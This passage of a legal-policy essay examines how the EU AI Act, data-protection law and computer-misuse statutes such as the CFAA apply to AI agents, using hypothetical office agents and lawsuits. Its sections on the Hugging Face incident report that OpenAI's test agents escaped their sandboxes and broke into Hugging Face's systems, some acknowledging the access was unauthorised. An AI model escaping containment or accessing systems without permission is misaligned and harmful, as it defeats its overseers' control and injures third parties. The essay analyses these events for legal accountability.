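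The Act applies to a provider that places a model or system on the EU market, or puts a system into service in the EU. "Placing on the market" means supplying a model or system there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for distribution or use, even free of charge. A model that its developer keeps in-house does not seem to meet that test. But "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than interpreting "market" to include a company's own offices. On this reading, the Act probably covers a model that its provider's staff in Dublin already use to write code.

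Article 2(6), one of two research exemptions, covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, so a general-purpose model that the company also means to sell would not qualify. To interpret "scientific", Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits scientific research to small quantities under controlled conditions. Pistillo leaves open whether that comparison holds. If it does, a company would struggle to claim the exemption for a test that its model had escaped.

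Article 2(8) is the bigger obstacle. It excludes any research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, even if the work is not scientific or the test does not stay contained. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI planned its tests for sandboxes, so it is hard to say that the company was running a real-world test, even if the agents turned it into one.

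The answer therefore depends on the history of the model:

- If the model was already on the EU market or in internal use there, Article 2(8) no longer protects the developer and the Act probably applies.
- If the developer released the model after the test, the position is less clear. The duties on systemic-risk models extend to risks during development, so the release might expose an earlier failure to assess them.
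- If the model never went on the market and the developer used it only in tests, the most natural reading leaves the case uncovered.

It is also unclear whether a test on American servers counts as "in the Union". The Act covers foreign providers when a system's output "is used in the Union", but it would be odd to say that the victim of a break-in uses the output.

The Commission takes a broader view of the Act. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. None of the triggers above refers to market effects, so the official's theory needs a basis elsewhere in the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's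 whole life cycle. That supports applying the Act to a model that the developer later releases, but gives much less support for applying it to one that is never released.

These arguments may soon be tested. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies.

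### A small firm with a downloaded model

Suppose an IT company with twelve employees downloads a free model, runs it in a loop and gives it administrator credentials for the servers of 60 clients, mostly dentists and shops. The agent then deletes the wrong backups.

The company rule would not cover the IT company, which spends far less than $1 billion. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same criticism of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also single out large developers. The firm that originally trained the model may be large enough to be covered, but the rule would govern that firm's own conduct, not what the IT company did with the credentials.

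A model rule also applies to the original developer. An open licence does not automatically exempt a model from the AI Act, and Arab 48 notes that the documentation exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. Release is the developer's last real chance to act, because it cannot recall copies from other people's computers, and this is a good reason to impose duties before release. However, those duties do not limit who can give the model permissions, or which ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related criticism of capability and compute thresholds, which determine what developers must do but do little to control who may obtain the capability downstream.

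A rule that attaches to uses works only if the law lists the use in question. Looking after a dentist's server is probably not listed, whereas running part of a power grid might be. A rule that attaches to the system fits best in principle, because the danger comes from the combination of running a model in a loop and giving it 60 sets of credentials. Under the AI Act, the IT company is probably both the provider and the deployer of the agent it assembled. But the agent is probably not high-risk, so the company may face few of the Act's heavier duties.

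### Combining the four

A legislature can attach the law to more than one of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep model and use rules in a smaller role, and they suggest hybrids in which training one very large model would bring the whole company under supervision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also sets out several kinds of threshold, including development cost, performance on tests and the number of commercial users. A company rule for the big laboratories and a system rule for everyone else would together cover both test cases.

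The drawback is that requirements overlap. Leicht blames much of the AI Act's confusion on the fact that one system can face general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. Leicht would rather regulate inputs, such as developers and computing power, and accept that some scams and other crimes will become easier. This position is coherent, but it would do little to help the dentists.

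Combining the rules also leaves the problem of timing, because training compute, intended purpose and annual spending do not change when an employee connects an agent to the bank.

### Duties that begin with reach

A trigger based on behaviour could start duties when a system becomes able to make certain kinds of change in connected software. The obvious candidates are making payments, running code on live systems and controlling infrastructure. No special duties would apply to the invoice agent while it only read emails, but they would start in June, when it was connected to the bank. The IT company would take on these duties when it handed over the administrator credentials, regardless of its size or which model it had downloaded. The AI Act takes this approach to a limited extent, since the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it designates a systemic-risk model, but the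 designation applies to the model for every customer, whatever each one connects to it.

The unreleased research model is harder to cover. OpenAI had not granted its agents internet access, so a trigger based on granted permissions would not have applied. A trigger based on actual reach would have imposed duties only after the agents had reached the internet, too late for precautions. The law could instead count any ability to run code, even in a sandbox, but that would cover almost every coding agent, including a student's. A company rule still looks better for this case.

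Reach is also a proxy, and firms could game it. Suppose duties start when an agent can spend €5,000 a day. A firm that runs 20 agents with a limit of €500 each can spend €10,000 a day without triggering those duties. The law could add up the limits across all of a firm's agents, but it would then be measuring the firm as well as the system.

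## Rules that depend on a purpose fixed in advance

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on a purpose that the provider writes down before anyone uses the system, whereas duties based on reach would start when an agent gained access to something. Data-protection law also starts from a purpose, but the organisation that handles the personal data sets it. Both laws are hard to apply to an agent that can do most office tasks.

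### How the Act finds a system's purpose

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use and setting its provider intends for it, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse, but the misuse does not change the system's class.

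Article 6 uses the intended purpose to decide which systems are high-risk. For Annex III, the test is whether the purpose includes one of the listed uses. The annex names eight broad areas, but only the specific uses listed within each area count. According to the European Commission, the provider makes this assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under EU law, can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

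A system with a listed purpose can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3), if its role is limited to one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate files
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions
- preparing for an assessment that comes later

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability or performance at work. Adding human approval alone does not qualify a system either, because the European Commission reasons that approval does not change what the system is for. Human approval would have saved the invoice firm €4,800, but it makes almost no difference to an agent's legal class.

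The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk, since a customer can use them for anything. The European Commission's draft answer is that it depends on how the provider presents the product. If the provider's documents describe a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

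Under this default, an agent offered for "any office task" with no exclusions would be a high-risk system even if every customer used it only for invoices. Vendors will presumably respond by writing exclusions into all their documents, which would protect them and leave their customers responsible for any high-risk use. The guidelines, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

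### One office agent, three tasks

Suppose a vendor sells a general office agent and consistently excludes recruitment and the other Annex III uses. A firm connects the agent to a mailbox, accounting software and a code repository. The model, the agent's loop and the vendor's standing instructions stay the same all week.

Suppose the firm tells the agent to sort 300 job applications. If the agent files them by vacancy and converts them to one format, the exemption can apply. If it scores the candidates or picks out the best five, it falls within point 4(a) of Annex III, even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The European Commission counts as filtering any analysis that influences who reaches the next stage. Scoring candidates' suitability is usually also profiling, which rules out the exemption.

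Because the vendor excluded this use, the firm has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) applies this rule to organisations that use a general tool, or create an agent, to sift CVs. Once the duties start in December 2027, such a firm would have to write technical documentation, assess and declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system, even though another company built it. It is less clear whether one manager who pastes in some CVs has changed a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

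On Tuesday the agent pays invoices, which is not a listed use, but a small change in its instructions could alter that. Suppose the firm asks it which customers should get 60 days to pay. If the customers are companies, the task stays outside Annex III, but judging whether individual consumers can pay is probably an assessment of creditworthiness under point 5(b). Sole traders are harder to classify. The European Commission treats them as natural persons, but considers that a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data.

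On Wednesday the agent writes code, which is not a listed use either. Nannini and colleagues say the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products and software, may apply if the code goes into such a product. They add that Annex III may apply if the agent helps run critical infrastructure.

The case is harder if the firm asks for a script that rejects every applicant with a long gap in their CV. The script follows a fixed rule, so it is probably not an AI system. The agent wrote the script and may also have chosen the rule. The European Commission would exempt a tool that drafts job descriptions using qualifications set by a recruiter, but would classify the tool as high-risk if it came up with the qualifications itself. By the same reasoning, an agent would be high-risk if it chose the rejection rule, but not if it only turned a recruiter's rule into code.

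| Task | Class under the AI Act | Other EU law that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or ranking applicants | High-risk | Data-protection law, including its limits on automated decisions |
| Paying invoices | Not high-risk, unless the agent also assesses people's creditworthiness | Data-protection and payment-services law |
| Writing code | Usually not high-risk, unless the agent has a safety role in critical infrastructure | Cyber Resilience Act, if the code goes into a connected product |

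Annex III covers the agent that ranks applicants but not the one that pays invoices, even though the first may change only a list and the second can empty a bank account. Annex III is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act does not aim to stop firms losing money. A rejected applicant is also much less likely to discover an error than a firm missing €4,800.

Classification can be difficult even when a system has a single, stable purpose. In March 2023 the German initiative appliedAI published a study of 106 business uses of AI, and its researchers could not clearly classify nearly 40% of them. They did the study before legislators had agreed on the final text, so the share of unclear uses may be different today. The Commission's worked examples should have reduced it.

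For agents, the draft guidelines also create a new uncertainty. One paragraph denies the exemption to any part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", apparently without conditions. An earlier paragraph does so only if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The narrower version makes more sense, since otherwise an agent that only converted CVs to one format would lose the exemption simply for being an agent. (The cross-reference that should explain this leads to a paragraph about natural persons.)

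### When behaviour changes after the assessment

A purpose can stay the same on paper while the agent's behaviour changes. The Act deals with later changes mainly through the concept of substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system that is already on the market or in use is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
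2. The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If another company made the change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

Suppose a firm buys a recruitment agent that its provider has assessed as a high-risk system. In March the firm connects it to a service that searches applicants' social media. If the provider's documents did not allow for such a tool, the connection is probably a substantial modification. The definition works well here because a known firm made a definite change on a known date.

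In June the firm adds 2,000 old interview reports for the agent to consult. Nannini and colleagues do not count looking up documents as a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. They treat choosing among documented tools or adapting within a single session the same way. But if the old reports favour graduates of two universities, adding them could shift the agent's rankings as much as retraining the model would.

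Over the year the agent also saves notes on which candidates the recruiters turned down, and it begins to rank people with career breaks lower. The model has not changed, nobody decided to change the rankings, and there may be no record of when they changed. Nannini and colleagues call this emergent drift and consider it the hardest case. They consider a system that retrains itself on data from use an easier case, because the retraining may count as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan and test for it.

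Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The provider must have determined the changes themselves, so a phrase as vague as "adapts to recruiters' preferences" does not seem enough to cover every later shift in an agent's behavior.

The difficulty comes partly from older product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, treats a software change as creating a new product if the change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues observe that this test suits an update released on a particular day, but an agent whose behaviour drifts has no release.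 They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

### Drift that nobody can trace

In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They reason that a provider must be able to tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the assessment. Without knowing this, the provider cannot show that the agent is accurate and robust, that its logs are adequate, that monitoring after sale works, or that people can oversee it as Article 14 requires. Article 15 supports their reasoning by requiring high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle.

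No court has tested this legal argument, and it applies only to drift the provider cannot trace. Nannini and colleagues accept that a provider could comply if it kept dated copies of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, compared its behaviour with the original results, and reassessed it when the difference passed a set threshold. The provider of the recruitment agent could restore the agent's memory from January, run the same 300 applications through the January and current versions, and check whether career breaks now counted against applicants. But they admit that nobody has published the evaluation methods a provider would need for systems made of several agents.

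They overstate the timing when they describe the requirements as already binding and the ban on selling such agents as current law. The Annex III duties had not started when they wrote, and the Omnibus has since postponed them, so no high-risk rule stops a company from selling a drifting recruitment agent today. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will also generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Drift through memory need not involve such a change, so an agent that a private firm bought before the duties began could drift for years without triggering them.

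Nannini and colleagues' remedy begins with what the agent does to the outside world. They want every provider to compile an exhaustive inventory of four things: the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the office agent, the inventory would include:

- the emails, payments and code changes it can make
- the route a CV takes from the mailbox to a ranked list
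- the accounting software, the bank and the code repository
- applicants, suppliers and staff

Each entry shows which laws might apply. For example, if one of the connected systems belongs to an energy company, the EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services may apply.

The inventory is a better guide to the office agent's legal position than a statement of purpose, because it would record that the agent ranks applicants. It helps less with drift, since it too is written at a particular time. An agent with a web browser has no finite list of connected systems, and an employee can add a connection in a minute. To stay accurate, the inventory would probably have to draw automatically on the agent's credentials and logs.

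### The Commission's answer to the critics

The Commission holds that the Act's existing definitions cover agents. In April, Nannini and colleagues complained that its AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically on agents. The Commission can answer that complaint better with the May draft.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy and a third invites the best candidates to interview. The European Commission would assess the agents as one system because their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Only functions that are genuinely separable and do not influence the decision can fall outside the high-risk class.

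The draft's treatment of general-purpose products also covers a vendor that leaves its product's purpose vague, and Article 25 covers a customer that changes the purpose. The Commission must review the list of uses in Annex III every year and can add new ones by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission has published a review of whether the lists of high-risk and prohibited systems need updating.

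Some duties also continue during use. Certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using them. They must update the assessment if relevant elements change (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Agents that are not high-risk are still subject to the transparency duties and to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Commission adopted final guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

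This is a good answer to the claim that agents fall outside the Act, but a less convincing one to Gardhouse and colleagues' objection that the Act assumes systems whose risks stay fairly stable. The draft confirms that the provider judges the intended use before release, and the duty to update an impact assessment applies only to some deployers of systems already classed as high-risk. An agent with an unlisted purpose can gain new tools and behaviours without anyone having to reassess its risk class, unless its new use is listed.

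The European Commission still has only a preliminary view of agents and has invited tenders for work on evaluating their safety and security. Uuk reports that the AI Act Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents on 16 November 2026 as a possible subject for its advice.

### Technical standards

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching requirement. The only standard available by October 2026 is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption from this standard covers Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. The standard also covers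 monitoring after sale, but following it does not show that a provider's agent is accurate or secure.

The standards that matter more for agents cover risk management, logging and oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament, they were still in development then. None of them is specifically about agents. Nannini and colleagues expect the risk-management standard to make providers consider how autonomous a system is, and the cybersecurity standard to address where to place limits on an agent's access. They infer this from the Act's requirements because most of the drafts were confidential when they wrote.

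The Future Society, a think tank, was more pessimistic. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". *Regulating AI Agents* is not fully independent of that view, since two of its three authors are associates at the think tank. But there is other evidence of difficulty. A group that writes standards for the Cyber Resilience Act decided to leave browsers with agent functions out of its browser standard, and the draft on AI risk management alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

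Outsiders also find it hard to see how the standards bodies make their choices. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, calls for the process to be more open.

Providers can comply without a standard, but they must then argue from the Act's general wording. Developers of general-purpose models are further from having standards. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any for them by October 2026, and that the voluntary code of practice it recommends instead gives no presumption of conformity.

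### Carrying personal data into a task nobody specified

The AI Act's high-risk classes depend on what a system is for, while data-protection law applies to each use of personal data, whatever software is involved. Under the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not then use it in ways incompatible with them. Whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as its link with the original purpose, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.

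Suppose a manager tells the office agent, which can now also open the personnel system, to email a client explaining why a project is late. The agent sees in the calendar that the lead engineer has been away and opens the personnel system to find out why. It reads a sick note that mentions surgery and tells the client that the engineer is recovering from an operation. The agent had permission for every step, and the email is polite and true. But the firm collected the sick note to administer sick pay, and nobody decided to use it for client relations.

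This use fails on almost every factor. Sick pay has little to do with keeping clients informed, health data is among the most sensitive kinds, and the engineer had no reason to expect the disclosure. If the agent had instead copied a customer's address from an order into a courier's booking form, that use would have followed naturally from the original one.

Spain's data-protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, the organisation that deploys an agent and decides why it processes data stays responsible, however autonomous the agent is.

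A human assistant could make the same mistake, but in many offices the assistant would have no access to the personnel system. Separate software and staff have kept much personal data close to its original purpose, often without anyone planning it. An agent with credentials for every system removes that barrier. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss this as a problem of contextual integrity, the idea that a flow of information should respect the norms of the setting it came from. They find that the AI Act does not adequately address agents that move between personal and professional settings, which leaves much of the problem to data-protection law.

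The United Kingdom has no AI Act, so the principle matters even more there. In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agentic AI, with four scenarios for the next two to five years. The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the report is early thinking and explicitly not guidance, though the ICO (2026) also said it would work with developers and deployers during the year so that they know what the law requires.

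According to the report, scale is the main difficulty with purpose limitation. The law firm Howes Percival explains that agents can process and generate so much personal data that the principle becomes harder to apply. Accountability and data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should use no more data than it needs, also become harder to apply. For example, an agent searching an inbox for an answer may need to read every email to find the one that contains it.

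Agents may also infer sensitive facts that nobody gave them. The office agent could have guessed at the engineer's illness from several hospital appointments in the calendar, without opening the sick note. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, advises organisations to cover such inferences in their data-protection impact assessments.

Lewis Silkin also warns of "purpose creep". It recommends setting a specific purpose for each processing activity, and advises organisations not to define purposes broadly just because an agent's abilities are open-ended. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. A purpose such as "helping staff with office work" would appear to cover the email to the client and nearly everything else, so the principle would protect nobody. "Administering sick pay" protects the engineer, but only if someone has attached that purpose to the sick note in a form the agent's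 software can enforce. Ordinary office systems restrict who can open a file far more often than they restrict what the file may be used for.

The Spanish guidance partly addresses this problem by calling on organisations to keep an agent's memory separate for each processing activity and each user, limit how long they keep it, and make it possible to erase a person's data. What the agent learned while handling sick pay would then not resurface in an email to a client. But this would not have helped the engineer, because the agent opened the personnel system again rather than relying on its memory.

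Purpose limitation works better than the AI Act's classes when uses change, because it applies to each new use as it happens, before anyone reclassifies a product. Enforcing it requires knowing where the data came from, though. The engineer might learn that the client knows about the operation, but the email does not show whether the agent found this in a sick note, a colleague's message or the calendar.

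A single request can fall outside both kinds of purpose. Suppose the manager next asks which engineers cause the most delays, and the agent answers with a ranking based on calendars and sick notes. The firm has reused the health data for another purpose it never specified. In the EU, it may also have turned a general office agent into a high-risk system, because Annex III covers monitoring workers' performance.

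## Authorisation and intent in computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse statutes prohibit certain acts on other people's computers, whatever software carries them out and whatever its maker's stated purpose. Because these statutes regulate actions and most long predate commercial AI agents, they are a good test of whether older law is enough. They work well against a person who deliberately uses an agent to break into a computer, but less well when a user lets an agent into an account that the website has closed to agents, or when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody meant it to access.

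### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which creates both crimes and a civil claim. Under its broadest offence, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises it, nobody may obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it. "Protected" excludes very little, since it covers practically anything connected to the internet. The other elements need more explanation:

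- Access. The Act does not define the word, but the Supreme Court has treated it as entering a computer system or a part of one.
- Authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. A police officer had looked up a number plate for money. The officer did not break the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that reason. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can close the gate, or whether contract terms can too.
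- Intent. The access must be intentional, so carelessness is not enough.
- Damage and loss. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Loss means the victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating, restoring data and revenue lost while a service is down.
- The $5,000 threshold. A victim who sues must show damage or loss and also meet one of five conditions. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

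Under the CFAA, copying a confidential file can be an offence even if nothing at the service changes, because obtaining information is enough.

Separate offences cover damage, and the Act grades them by state of mind. Someone who breaks in and recklessly causes damage commits a more serious offence than someone who breaks in and causes it without recklessness. The break-in has to be intentional in both cases. Recklessness about the damage therefore cannot make up for a lack of intent to enter. (Another offence, which suits viruses, requires no access, but the sender must intend the damage.)

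### When the user agrees and the website does not

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California under the CFAA and California's similar statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Amazon alleged that the assistant entered password-protected areas through customers' accounts and disguised its automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law against "breaking and entering" (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*, 2026).

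Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power's customers had given it their Facebook passwords, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still deny Power access, and that Power broke the CFAA by continuing to access the site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The district court in Amazon's case granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity and did not accept that an agent necessarily inherits its user's authorisation.

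The Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction on 4 August 2026, finding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either statute. It reasoned that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon's website, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court focused on who accesses the site rather than on whether Perplexity had authorisation. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, Amazon's refusal to authorise it makes no difference under the CFAA.

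The digital-rights group EFF had argued for this result and thinks it is legally and technically right because users operate the tool. This argument is convincing for a browser. If Amazon had won, a website could have used a criminal statute to decide which software its customers could shop with.

But the ruling may not extend to every agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided on the facts presented, and at this stage it judged only whether Amazon was likely to succeed. *Power Ventures* also remains a precedent. An agent that runs on its provider's own servers and logs in with a customer's stored password looks more like Power's software than Comet does.

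Amazon can still try to block agents technically or rely on its contracts with customers. In theory it could also argue that a customer who uses a banned agent lacks authorisation, which would raise the question *Van Buren* left open, but few shops will want to sue their customers.

The ruling also makes the second problem harder. If the user accesses whatever the agent accesses, someone who asked the agent for a toothbrush might count as having entered a part of the system they had never heard of and had no intent to enter.

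### When nobody intended the access

Most of the CFAA's elements are easy to find in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents entered the company's systems without its consent and took private code, and the cost of investigating must have been well over $5,000. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Intent is missing, because OpenAI had planned for the agents to stay in their sandboxes.

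Some agents wrote that their actions were unauthorised. If employees had written this, a court could treat their knowledge as the company's. But Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This makes it easier to attribute the agents' acts to OpenAI, but an instrument has no intent to attribute to the company. The agents' reasoning may still show what OpenAI's staff could have discovered by reading it.

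OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack the practice targets in the test. OpenAI had the right to attack those targets, so this was not intent to enter anyone else's computers without authorisation.

Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 that the attack was a concrete example of agents "exposing gaps" in the law on cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases.

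Ohm thought that victims still had some remedy. He pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and praised the common law for adapting to new situations. He also proposed giving consumers a right under the CFAA to sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already allows civil suits, but plaintiffs must prove that one of the same offences was committed, so a new right would help only if it dropped or weakened the intent requirement. For serious injuries and deaths, he recommended strict liability, which needs no proof of fault.

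*OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) describes a more confident analysis, which draws on the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko and concludes that existing law already determines who pays when an agent goes rogue. This is compatible with much of what Ohm said, because Ohm's doubts were mainly about crime, and a company may have to pay for carelessness without having committed one.

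The gap also exists outside the United States. The offence in section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to secure access and knows that it is unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems likewise requires member states to punish intentional access without right.

All of these laws apply fairly easily to people who use AI to attack computer systems. Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos, described a model that led attackers into a water facility's control network. The attackers had the necessary intent, whatever the model contributed. Baker McKenzie reports that a June 2026 executive order tells the Department of Justice to prioritise such cases, including the use of agents to access data for an unlawful purpose. The order does not resolve cases in which nobody had an unlawful purpose.

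### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the California statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to access them. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

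The words "causing to be accessed" help LASST because they can cover a company that causes a break-in without carrying it out itself. The Ninth Circuit found that Amazon would probably fail under the same California statute, but state courts do not have to follow a federal court's view of state law. The facts of the two cases also differ, since OpenAI both developed and ran the agents.

LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers had actual knowledge or were in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its evidence includes OpenAI's decisions to switch off cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. In American law, wilful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so ignoring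 an obvious risk is not enough. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board before the attack but did not grasp its importance, which looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

LASST also relies on AB 316, the California law under which a defendant may not plead that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law may help less than it appears to, because it preserves other defences, including those about causation and foreseeability, as Baker McKenzie notes. The plaintiff must also still prove every element of the claim. OpenAI can argue that it did not know what the AI was doing without arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although a judge might find the two arguments hard to separate.

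LASST faces a further difficulty because nobody hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but was not acting. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another statute, but only if the plaintiff was itself injured. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in a 2023 case about the insurer Aetna, provided the organisation did not do the work for the lawsuit.

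The nonprofit seeks an injunction rather than damages. Its proposed terms include a ban on OpenAI knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. That ban largely repeats the statute, and OpenAI might not breach it if agents escaped without its knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In its defence, it points to its published technical report, its slower development and a model it held back for failing its safety standards, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). The case was still pending on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described OpenAI as fighting it.

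Florida's suit does not rely on hacking law. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the main claim is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous advice. On 28 September, Uthmeier cited the summer's hacks in a motion for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

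Under this route, Florida does not have to show that OpenAI meant to enter anyone's computer. Uthmeier also argues that the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, without separate proof of irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). But advertising is a narrow basis for an order against developing new models, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test and the model that mainly drove the attack was not on sale.

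OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and that governments have a role in setting safety standards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The company has since said the pause ended on 1 October. In November, Dickinson Wright still described Florida as seeking the injunction.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another suit against OpenAI on 16 November. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Foreseeability is normally enough to support a claim of carelessness, but it does not prove that someone intended a break-in.

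### The AI Agent Accountability Act

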